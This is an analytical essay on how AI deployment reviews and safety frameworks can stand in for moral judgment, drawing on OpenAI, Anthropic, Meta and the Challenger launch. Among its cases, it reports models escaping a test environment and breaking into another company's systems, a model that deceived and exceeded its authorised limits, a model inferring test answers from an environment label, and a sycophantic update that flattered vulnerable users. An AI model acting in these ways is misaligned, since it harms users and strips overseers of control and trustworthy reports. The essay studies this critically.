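# When formal safety review displaces moral judgment in AI deployment

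## What a deployment review decides and what it leaves open

A deployment review consists of the checks and approvals that an organisation requires before releasing or using an AI system. Developers review new models, and their customers, including armed forces, may run their own reviews before adopting a system. Reviewers mostly check whether the system met requirements written in advance. A release also raises the moral question of whether it is right to go ahead, given who gains, who suffers harm and what the alternatives are.

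Critics of formal review worry that people will treat passing a review as the answer to a moral question that the review did not cover. This can be called displacement. One reply is that formal review makes people look for harms they would rather not find and gives cautious employees a recognised way to delay a launch. Both could be true of the same company at the same time.

A sign-off is a named person's or body's recorded approval at one step of a review. A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which risks it tests for and what it must do when a model reaches a set level, called a threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists features these frameworks share, including commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities arrive before the protections do. Red-teaming is testing in which people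 or programs deliberately try to make a system behave harmfully. More than 100 outside red-teamers, speaking a total of 45 languages, tested GPT-4o before OpenAI launched it in 2024, according to the company's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

An audit is an examination against stated criteria by someone who did not do the work. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that something close to an audit began in November 2026, when four outside organisations started evaluating its models and safeguards from within the company. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power have long relied on safety cases, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes them as still an "aspirational north star".

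### From a trained model to a release

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has published its approval chain in some detail, mainly in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework deals with "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Under it, the company tracks three kinds of capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds for each. A model that reaches the High threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release, while one that reaches the Critical threshold needs them during development.

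OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to a summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The reviewers assess the safeguards along with the model. Before internal deployment, staff test whether the model can get around security restrictions and how easily they can monitor it, partly by replaying records of earlier coding sessions. Employees then use it for ordinary work, in which it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before a public release, staff run more evaluations and review the alerts that monitoring raised during internal use. Outsiders also test the most capable models.

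Some tests in a deployment review cannot stop a launch. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks then in use: automated evaluations of skills such as mathematics and coding, hands-on trials by experienced staff, safety evaluations, red-teaming, and a trial with a small number of users. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Staff used tests for hallucination and deception more to track overall progress than to decide whether to launch. In the same post, OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as a possible reason to block a launch, even when nobody could measure it perfectly.

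The paperwork is more exact for severe harm. Staff run automated tests on every model the framework covers and compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive," such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study by outsiders. If the model needs safeguards, staff also write a Safeguards Report covering the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguard against each, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk remains. The group then recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes changes.

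Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, the group behind this kind of assessment. OpenAI disputes that and says the team remains.

The advisory group's sign-off is only a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership and can review decisions and demand reports, and the board itself can reverse a decision.

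OpenAI described this chain in April 2025, and parts of the text are now out of date. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's obligations as a charity, pointed out in September 2026 that the company had not updated the framework since, although it restructured in October 2025. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business, and is responsible for safety and security across all of OpenAI. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it can require protective measures, up to halting a release. The order of the steps seems unchanged. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document written to satisfy Californian and European rules, refers readers to the 2025 appendix for the company's deployment governance. The November document keeps the same advisory group and committee.

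In an Associated Press interview that Fortune (2025) republished, the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, said that it could request delays but declined to say whether it had ever halted a release. As a witness in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*, he testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up models on many other occasions. The campaigners at Not For Private Gain, who quote this testimony, doubt that part-time directors with no publicly known dedicated staff can supervise a company this size. The testimony is decent evidence that the committee intervenes, but not of what it asks, since the public does not know when or why it stepped in.

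OpenAI's Astra model shows how a capability threshold can affect development. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which it had not yet released. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in one kind of training and a hold on the company's largest planned run. *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, reported that Astra did meet the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so.

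So a formal rule coincided with real and expensive restraint. It is harder to say how much credit the rule deserves, because OpenAI was also reacting to a July incident in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The rule was also unfinished. OpenAI had committed to halting development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and Not For Private Gain complains that it improvised them for Astra instead of working from a standard set in advance.

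### What a pass establishes

Under the published framework, nobody in this chain has to record a judgment on whether releasing the model is right. The advisory group uses what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment" to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether safeguards are sufficient. The chief executive's decision to accept the remaining risk is more clearly a moral one, because it accepts risk on behalf of strangers. The framework specifies who makes that decision but not what that person should consider beyond the group's recommendations.

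Later documents and agreements narrow the gap a little. Under its 2026 governance framework, OpenAI must document why a model's remaining risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification. These are still very large risks, such as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The restructuring agreements go further in principle, because directors deciding on safety and security may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity. That is a substantive standard, but OpenAI has not published what it counts as a safety or security decision. In the Associated Press interview, Kolter said the committee's remit ranges from weapons of mass destruction to the mental health of chatbot users.

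It helps to write out the inference that someone makes in moving from a passed review to a justified release:

1. The model passed its review.
2. If a model passes its review, its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm.
3. If its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, releasing it is right.
4. Therefore, releasing the model is right.

Premise 2 can fail because tests miss things. OpenAI acknowledges this by treating any one-time test of a frontier model as a lower bound on what the model can do. Premise 3 fails because a model that poses no danger of mass death might still be wrong to release. It might feed the delusions of a small number of vulnerable users, for example, or its main customer might want it for something unjust. Better testing repairs premise 2 but not premise 3. Formal review displaces moral judgment when people rely on premise 3 without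 noticing.

The political philosopher John Rawls distinguishes pure from imperfect procedural justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In pure procedural justice, there is no standard for the right result apart from the procedure. If people freely make a series of fair bets, any resulting distribution of money is fair. In imperfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard, and the procedure can fail to meet it. Rawls's example is the criminal trial, which should convict defendants only if they committed the offence. A court may follow every rule and still convict an innocent person.

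A safety review, like a trial, can reach the wrong conclusion. Whether a model helps somebody build a weapon does not depend on whether the advisory group met and voted. In its own rules, OpenAI commits to re-examining safeguards if evidence suggests they are not working, which would be pointless if passing the earlier review had made the release safe.

One objection to this comparison is that part of the moral question may have no independent standard that anyone could agree on. Reasonable people disagree about how much risk is worth how much benefit, yet someone has to decide, and perhaps a fair procedure is the most anyone can ask for. Rawls allowed something similar for legislation. When justice permits any of several laws, the actual vote of a just legislature settles which of them is just.

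It seems right that a fair procedure can make its result fair, but only if the procedure is fair to the people who live with the result. That gives limited support to a company's internal review. At OpenAI, leadership picks the advisers and makes the decision, outside experts contribute when the company asks them to, and the people who would bear the risk have no vote. The attorneys general represent the public to some extent, but their negotiations concerned the company's structure. At most, then, such a review could settle a choice among options that other arguments had already shown to be acceptable.

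### Accepted and justified

People can accept a release that is not morally justified. A decision to release a system has perceived legitimacy when employees, customers, judges or the public regard it as proper, and researchers can measure this with a survey. The decision is morally justified if good enough reasons support it, which a survey of attitudes cannot settle. People may go along with a harmful release because a respected committee approved it, or resent a harmless one because nobody consulted a committee.

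Procedural legitimation is the gain in acceptance that an action receives because it went through a recognised procedure, whatever its merits. This gain can be justified. If a review reliably catches dangerous models, a pass is evidence of safety, and people have good reason to trust the model more after hearing of it. They make a mistake if they also become more confident about matters that nobody reviewed.

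### Three forms of displacement

Displacement is too vague to test as it stands because it covers at least three different things, each of which could be tested separately.

The people with the power to stop a release may never ask whether it is right, because everyone assumes that the review has dealt with that question. A safety report that covers only safety doesn't prove this happened, since they may have discussed the question in a product meeting or at the board. An investigator would need minutes, messages or testimony from every place where somebody could have stopped the release. A record of decision-makers raising and answering the question would refute the claim that they never asked it, even if they answered it badly.

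Someone may raise the question, but the people in charge may discount the objection because of its form, either because it is an impression where they expect a metric or because it fits no category on their list. OpenAI may have done this in April 2025, when it launched a GPT-4o update even though some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off. A measured result is often better evidence than a hunch, so displacement occurs only where the discount is larger than the difference in reliability warrants. The best way to test for it would be to give decision-makers the same warning in two forms, with the same support, and see whether their decisions differ.

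Someone may also later answer moral criticism by citing an approval as if the reviewers had settled the moral question. For example, a spokesperson might respond to doubts about whether a military strike was right by saying that a lawyer had cleared it. Reusing an approval isn't wrong in itself. OpenAI expects most deployments to rely largely on safeguards already tested for earlier ones, which is reasonable as long as the claim is still about severe harm. To establish whether an approval had displaced moral judgment, an investigator would compare what the reviewers examined with what the speaker later said they had shown. There was no displacement if the reviewers did consider the moral question, or if the speaker claimed no more than they had found.

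Displacement differs from skipping a review, where a company releases a system without completing the steps it promised, and from faking one by inventing results or hiding bad ones. Not For Private Gain notes that some critics have claimed OpenAI's release of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex violated California's AI safety laws. If they are right, that is a failure to comply, which would not be evidence for or against displacement. The line between displacement and faking can blur when reviewers are merely careless, as with the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost to fire in 2006, whose compilers had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A regulator can deal with skipping and faking by making people carry out the review honestly, but displacement can occur even when every test was sound, every report was accurate and everyone who signed believed what they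 were signing.

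## How a moral question is turned into a threshold or a rule

Before a review can start, a company has to replace the question of whether a release is right with one that a score or a written rule can answer. That takes five decisions, and each of them settles part of the moral question:

1. Which harms are in scope? The answer determines whose injuries can stop a release.
2. What will staff measure? Rare, slow or hard-to-trace harms may not show up at all.
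3. What will they compare the result with? A product can look safe beside a dangerous rival and dangerous beside no product.
4. How much is too much? Any limit above zero accepts some harm to strangers for the sake of other benefits.
5. Who may accept the risk that remains? Often it is someone who will not bear it.

### Which harms are in scope

OpenAI is unusually explicit about which capabilities it tracks most closely. Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, a capability qualifies only if the resulting risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A risk is net new if the same kind of attacker could not have caused the harm, at that scale or cost, with tools from about 2021.

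Being hard to measure doesn't make a harm less bad. In defence of requiring harms to be measurable, a company can't enforce a threshold on something it can't measure, and OpenAI keeps a second list of dangers it is still learning to test for. That list includes nuclear and radiological weapons, partly because nobody can study them fully without access to classified information.

Persuasion is on neither list. OpenAI tracked it under the original 2023 framework and dropped it in 2025 because it did not fit the criteria. The company now handles persuasion through rules on model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were split and that some praised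 the clearer categories.

A year later, OpenAI put much the same harm back in scope in a different document, its May 2026 governance framework, which covers "harmful manipulation" such as election interference. But OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory and does not yet estimate how likely or severe the harm is. It prefers to watch for misuse after release rather than test for it beforehand.

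Companies do test for harms outside these frameworks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's public account of that model's tests and safeguards, covers self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance among users under 18. It also describes training the model not to take part in romantic roleplay with them. A bad result on these tests would not trigger the Preparedness Framework's rule against release, although OpenAI could still hold a model back for other reasons. A contract that permits "any lawful use" sets its scope more crudely, by leaving the law to decide which uses are allowed.

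### One chatbot, several verdicts

Suppose a companion chatbot has 10 million users who each send it 1,000 messages a year, and it seriously harms one user in 100,000 every year. That is 100 people harmed over 10 billion messages, or one for every 100 million messages. Even if everyone accepts these figures, the company can reach opposite verdicts by setting up the test differently. The limits and rival products in this table are imaginary.

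| What the company chooses | Its test | What it finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count per message | At most one harm per 10 million messages | One per 100 million | Pass |
| Count per user | At most one harm per million users a year | One per 100,000 | Fail |
| Compare with a rival companion | Fewer harms than a rival that harms one user in 50,000 | Half the rival's rate | Pass |
| Compare with a general assistant | No more harms than an assistant that harms one user in a million | Ten times the assistant's rate | Fail |
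| Count all users together | At most one harm per 50,000 users | One per 100,000 | Pass |
| Count users under 18 separately | At most one harm per 50,000 users | One per 12,500 | Fail |

The last row assumes that 500,000 of the users are under 18 and that 40 of the 100 victims are among them.

Counting harm per message can make a product look safer while it hurts more people. Say the company makes its chatbot more absorbing, so that people send twice as many messages and the number of victims rises from 100 to 150. The harm rate falls by a quarter, to one victim per 133 million messages, even though 50 more people are hurt. The rate is useful to an engineer checking how often a filter fails, but it is a poor guide to whether the product should be on sale, because the harm is done to people, not messages.

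Counting harms per user is better, but it isn't neutral either. If the chatbot grows to 40 million users and the rate of harm stays the same, it will harm 400 people a year, yet no user faces a greater risk than before. Whether the larger release is harder to justify depends on an old dispute in ethics. Some philosophers add up harms and benefits across everyone, so for them the total matters. Others ask whether each person could reasonably object to the risk imposed on them, in which case growth alone changes little.

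Choosing a comparison means assuming an answer to a factual question as well as a moral one. If all 10 million users would otherwise have used the more dangerous rival, the chatbot spares 100 people a year, but if they would otherwise have used no companion, it adds 100 victims. Even if the users did come from the rival, it isn't obvious that a company deserves credit for selling something less harmful than a product that perhaps nobody should sell.

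Who gets counted also matters. A company whose terms of service ban minors might count only permitted users. This would exclude 40 child victims for breaking the terms and leave 60 victims among 9.5 million people, or about one in 158,000.

A numerical limit can leave room for argument. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested that the risk of death an industrial activity imposes on a member of the public is generally unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below one in a million a year. Anyone running a risk between those limits has to reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. If the chatbot's harms were deaths, its risk would fall in this middle range, and the company would have to show why it could not reasonably prevent more of them.

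The same chatbot would probably fall outside both of OpenAI's frameworks. One hundred victims is far short of the thousands in the Preparedness Framework, and the figure of 50 deaths in the 2026 governance framework refers to a single incident. With a billion users, the chatbot would harm 10,000 people a year, but each in a separate incident.

### Rivals as the comparison

For some thresholds, OpenAI compares a model with a fixed point in the past. A model reaches the High level in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, relative to unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline makes gradual increases in risk easier to see. If each of ten successive models raises a risk by 10 percent over the one before, each increase looks small, but the risk ends up about 2.6 times as high.

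A 2025 clause on "marginal risk" allows OpenAI to adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the new framework came shortly after reports that OpenAI had cut the time it spent on safety reviews.

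Rivals can also affect a decision without anyone invoking the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. The framework does not require a public announcement of that step.

One can reasonably argue for comparing a model with its rivals, because if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, strict safeguards on one more model will stop few attacks and may keep useful tools from defenders. But many small additions can together do great damage. In his 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, Jonathan Glover imagines 100 bandits raiding a village where 100 people each have a bowl of 100 beans for lunch. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can claim to have made no difference,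 but together they have taken everyone's lunch.

OpenAI's conditions are a partial answer. The company could not use the clause to become the least careful developer, and outsiders would know if it had used the clause. But several developers could each decide that their own addition to the risk isn't "meaningful", even though the combined increase may be large enough to matter. The least careful company would also still have some influence over everyone else's standards.

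Anthropic, the company behind Claude, went further on 24 February 2026, when it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a commitment to pause development and deployment (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an account by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, describes how the original policy defined levels of capability and the protections each would need to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic had committed to pausing if it could not put those protections in place before a model reached the next level.

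Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, reported the company's main argument that the industry had not reached the agreement about risks that Anthropic had hoped for. The company argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, which could make the world less safe. In a statement relayed by Firstpost, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the old rule as a binary trigger that the company had replaced with more flexible responses. An executive had argued that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead".

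Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports with provision for outside review, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

Under its old rule, Anthropic asked whether its protections were adequate for the model it was building. In arguing for the new policy, it also asks whether stopping would leave the world better off, given what other companies would do. This new question is arguably closer to the real moral question, because it concerns what will happen to people. Critics of formal review ought to see some good in a company reconsidering a rule on moral grounds.

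However, the answer depends on a forecast about competitors, made by a company that profits from continuing. Every other developer can make the same forecast, and if they all do, nobody pauses, even if each would prefer a general pause to a race. A promise to stop when others stop could help, but only if the others believed it. The old commitment was valuable partly because it made it harder for Anthropic to talk itself out of a pause.

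In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Some have concluded that safety promises from AI companies are worthless, and many expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety as long as it doesn't interfere much with its business plans. The change shows how little a voluntary threshold guarantees once keeping to it would hurt the company, though it doesn't prove bad faith, since Anthropic's forecast about its rivals may well be right.

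### When tests no longer settle a threshold

A threshold is useful only if tests can show whether a model has crossed it. Researchers call a test saturated when models score so highly that it no longer distinguishes between them. Anthropic faced this problem in February 2026, when it needed to know whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a level of autonomy in AI research that would require stronger protections. The company admitted in its *System Card* (2026), quoted by lifearchitect (2026) in *The Memo*, that most of the automated tests no longer provided useful evidence for ruling this out.

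The decision then rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic argued that the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and inferred that the risk from automated research was very low. Estimates of how much the model raised productivity ranged from 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 and a mean of 152.

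Opus 4.6 had already exceeded at least one numerical limit, but this did not settle the matter. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the model, using experimental supporting software, achieved a 427-fold speedup on a task whose threshold was 100-fold. Anthropic had associated a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz thought the release decision was correct but the system for making it had broken down, though he considered every other company's system worse. A LessWrong post of the same name argued more sharply that if a model aces every test for a property, the company should either presume the model has that property or accept that it needed better tests.

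That seems to be a fair criticism of the tests, but it doesn't show that the staff were wrong. People who use a model every day may know more about its limits than a benchmark can show. Still, 16 people is a small sample, their productivity estimates varied enormously, and they worked for the company that wanted to release the model. Anthropic did take one precaution from the higher level, which was to prepare a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work.

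Expert judgment pushed OpenAI in the other direction with Astra. The model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the flaws in training, so staff built a newer version of the test from recently disclosed ones. Experts also tested the model on a real browser and operating system, supervising it for safety but offering no ideas. Astra broke into a test build of the browser after 29 hours and adapted the attack to the official release in another 12.

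The definition of Critical was still open to interpretation because it refers to "many" hardened systems. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests, but OpenAI classed the model as Critical anyway. OpenAI had already tightened security while it was unsure, and its governance framework describes the same caution in other cases of doubt. Choosing whether to presume danger or safety when the evidence is inconclusive is a moral judgment about which mistake is worse.

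The limits can be as uncertain as the results. OpenAI calls it "difficult" to set them for several new biology tests. In one, the model predicts how mutations change the function of a human protein. Astra scored 0.40 against a preliminary limit of 0.60, which the company chose after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. For a test of laboratory troubleshooting, staff set the limit at the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with doctorates. That choice is reasonable, but there is no biological reason to use the 80th percentile rather than the 50th. OpenAI retired another test partly because some versions of the model had inferred the number of correct answers from a label in the test environment.

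A threshold system can also fail before anyone tests whether a model has crossed the threshold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had underestimated what the escaped model could do and so had not been monitoring it. OpenAI decided that its framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. In late September, it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

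Whatever the tests show, someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind (2025) describes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" as part of its process. OpenAI's leadership determined that the safeguards for Astra were sufficient for a public launch.

### Meta's chatbot rulebook

For chatbots' everyday conversations, companies often write rules with examples instead of numerical thresholds. Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages, defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported that the document allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it.

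The rules allowed a chatbot to comment on a child's attractiveness, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. So the drafters had recognised a danger and turned it into a question about wording. A reviewer could then check whether each phrase was allowed without asking whether a chatbot should flirt with children at all.

Other rules followed the same pattern. Meta banned hate speech but allowed statements that demeaned people for characteristics such as race, so a chatbot was allowed to argue that Black people were less intelligent than white people. It could write a false story that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection if it added a disclaimer. It could produce an image of a man threatening a woman with a chainsaw, but not of him attacking her. The drafters noted that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

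Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. It removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, which he said prohibited sexualised content about children. He said such conversations should never have been allowed and acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters raised and declined to share the updated document.

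If Stone is right, staff from several departments approved examples that contradicted the company's own policy. They may have assumed that someone else had checked the examples, which would be a clear case of displacement. But some of them may have considered the examples and found them acceptable. That would be bad moral judgment, and a change of procedure might not fix it. The list of approvals doesn't show which of these happened, but it does show that adding an ethicist to a chain of sign-offs doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop an obviously wrong rule.

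Senator Edward Markey (2025) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had produced and approved the document, how examples got into it, and whether red-teaming staff used it. He also complained that Meta had changed the rules only after Reuters made them public.

His letter illustrates the best reply to critics of explicit rules, which is that a written rule gives outsiders much more to criticise than private judgment does. If Meta had left these decisions to each contractor's discretion, some chatbots might have behaved just as badly, but there would have been no written policy for a journalist to quote, and no senator could have asked who approved it. Likewise, when Anthropic withdrew a commitment, its critics could point to exactly what it had promised.

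The reply works only if outsiders can read the rule. Meta's document was internal, and children were using the chatbots before the public learned of the document. Some laws now require large developers to publish their safety frameworks, but a published figure can also hide a moral choice. The maker of the imaginary companion chatbot could truthfully advertise one serious harm per 100 million messages. Outsiders would need to know how many messages its users sent to work out that this meant 100 people harmed a year.

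## Which objections count as evidence in a review

Even when a company chooses its tests and limits carefully, its staff will sometimes have a worry that none of the tests covers. Whether that worry can stop a launch depends on the review's rules of evidence, which companies seldom write down in one place. Under these rules, only some tests are blocking, meaning that a bad result stops the launch. The rules also determine whether, when the evidence is inconclusive, the people who want to launch have to show that the system is safe enough or the people who object have to show that it isn't.

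OpenAI has placed this burden differently for different risks. With Astra in August 2026, doubt was enough for it to tighten security. The next month, OpenAI argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own outputs. Under that rule, doubt would be a reason not to continue. But in April 2025, when the concern was ChatGPT's personality, OpenAI resolved doubt in favour of launching.

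### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI regularly updated its personality and helpfulness. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI later concluded that the changes had together weakened the reward signal that limited sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

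The company put the update through four kinds of check:

| Check | What staff looked at | Could it block a launch? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on set questions in mathematics, coding and chat | Not described as blocking | Generally good |
| Spot checks, or "vibe checks" | Impressions of experienced model designers | Not in this case | Some said the model "felt" slightly off |
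| Safety evaluations | Mostly help for malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide | Yes | No failure reported |
| A/B tests | Ratings and usage among a small group of users | Not described as blocking | Users seemed to like it |

None of these tested for sycophancy. OpenAI's published guide to model behaviour discouraged it, and researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but that research was not yet part of the launch process.

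OpenAI describes the decision as whether to withhold the update despite good results, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". Under that framing, the launch would go ahead unless the testers had enough evidence to stop it. OpenAI chose to launch, citing the positive signals from users, and has since called that decision "the wrong call". It completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday staff could see problems with the model's behavior, and on Monday they began restoring an earlier version.

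OpenAI says nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. But *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), cites three employees who said that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem, apparently before the launch. If they are right, the objection was much more specific than "slightly off". They spoke after the problem was widely known, so hindsight may have sharpened their memories, but dated Slack messages could show whether they are right.

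According to the investigation, trial users were more likely to return daily to the new version, and the rate of return had become an important measure of success for ChatGPT. The testers' objections therefore conflicted with a commercial goal as well as a metric. An outsider can't tell which of the two led to the decision, so the objections may not have been overruled simply because they were weaker evidence.

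Rolling back the update did not restore a clearly safe model either. OpenAI reverted to a version from March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT, and three of them died. The April update was public for only a few days, so it is unlikely to account for most of these cases.

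### Has unease blocked a launch since?

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to let bad behaviour block a launch based on qualitative signals, even when A/B tests looked good. That July, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had not arranged any independent check of its corrective actions. The public also did not know who had approved the April update or what threshold it had to meet.

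There is good evidence that OpenAI kept the part about behaviour. In September 2026 it cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised limits and at reporting its own actions. Tests for deception were mostly not blocking in early 2025, but OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a blocking alignment evaluation that now comes before internal use.

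It's less clear that unease can stop anything without a bad score. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributed the September decision to researchers' concerns, but the researchers had test results to support them. A closer example is from July 2026, when, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff paused internal access to a model after it failed in ways that the pre-deployment evaluations had missed, then built new evaluations from those failures. Even then, staff were reacting to what the model had done, and the pause affected employees, not a public launch.

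None of these was a decision to hold back a model with good scores because testers disliked it, which is the situation the promise was about. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI has never done so, because a company has little reason to announce that it held back an update over a hunch, and the board safety committee's reasons for requesting delays remain private.

### The Challenger launch

The best-known dispute over an unquantified objection took place on the evening of 27 January 1986, when 34 people at three sites held a telephone conference about whether NASA should launch the space shuttle Challenger the next morning. Forecasters expected the temperature to fall to 22°F (about −5.5°C) overnight. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, suspected that cold impaired the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints. The company recommended against launching, which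 it had never done before, according to *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an account by the safety consultancy Aerossurance.

NASA's managers challenged the data, and they had some reason to. Morton Thiokol had sent them the same figures it had used to support earlier launches, and hot gas had leaked past an O-ring on a launch at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later told the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the disaster, that he had been asked to quantify his concern and could not. He also testified that contractors normally had to show it was safe to fly, but that night the engineers felt they had to prove it was not.

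Morton Thiokol's managers asked for a private break and used it to reverse the recommendation without seeking their engineers' agreement. One manager was told to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

The engineers' worry could have been quantified. The Rogers Commission found O-ring damage on all four earlier flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of 20 flights at 66°F or above. The discussion had focused on flights with damage, which hid the pattern. The statistician Edward Tufte argued that a chart of every flight would probably have changed the decision. Boisjoly and several co-authors replied in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002) that Tufte had misunderstood the engineers' argument and the data available to them. Aerossurance also doubts that anyone had gathered all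 the figures in one place.

The demand for data was reasonable in itself, and it might have saved the crew if it had come months earlier. But it came the night before the launch, when the engineers had no time to meet it. Because NASA would fly if they failed, the demand largely settled the decision to launch.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2015) studied the three most controversial apparent rule violations and found that in each, people had acted "completely in accordance with NASA rules". The Commission, for example, had taken NASA's "waivers" to mean that managers recklessly set requirements aside, when a waiver was a formal procedure. Vaughan had been looking for corporate misconduct, which she defined by the breaking of rules, and had begun with roughly the obvious explanation, that managers broke the rules under pressure.

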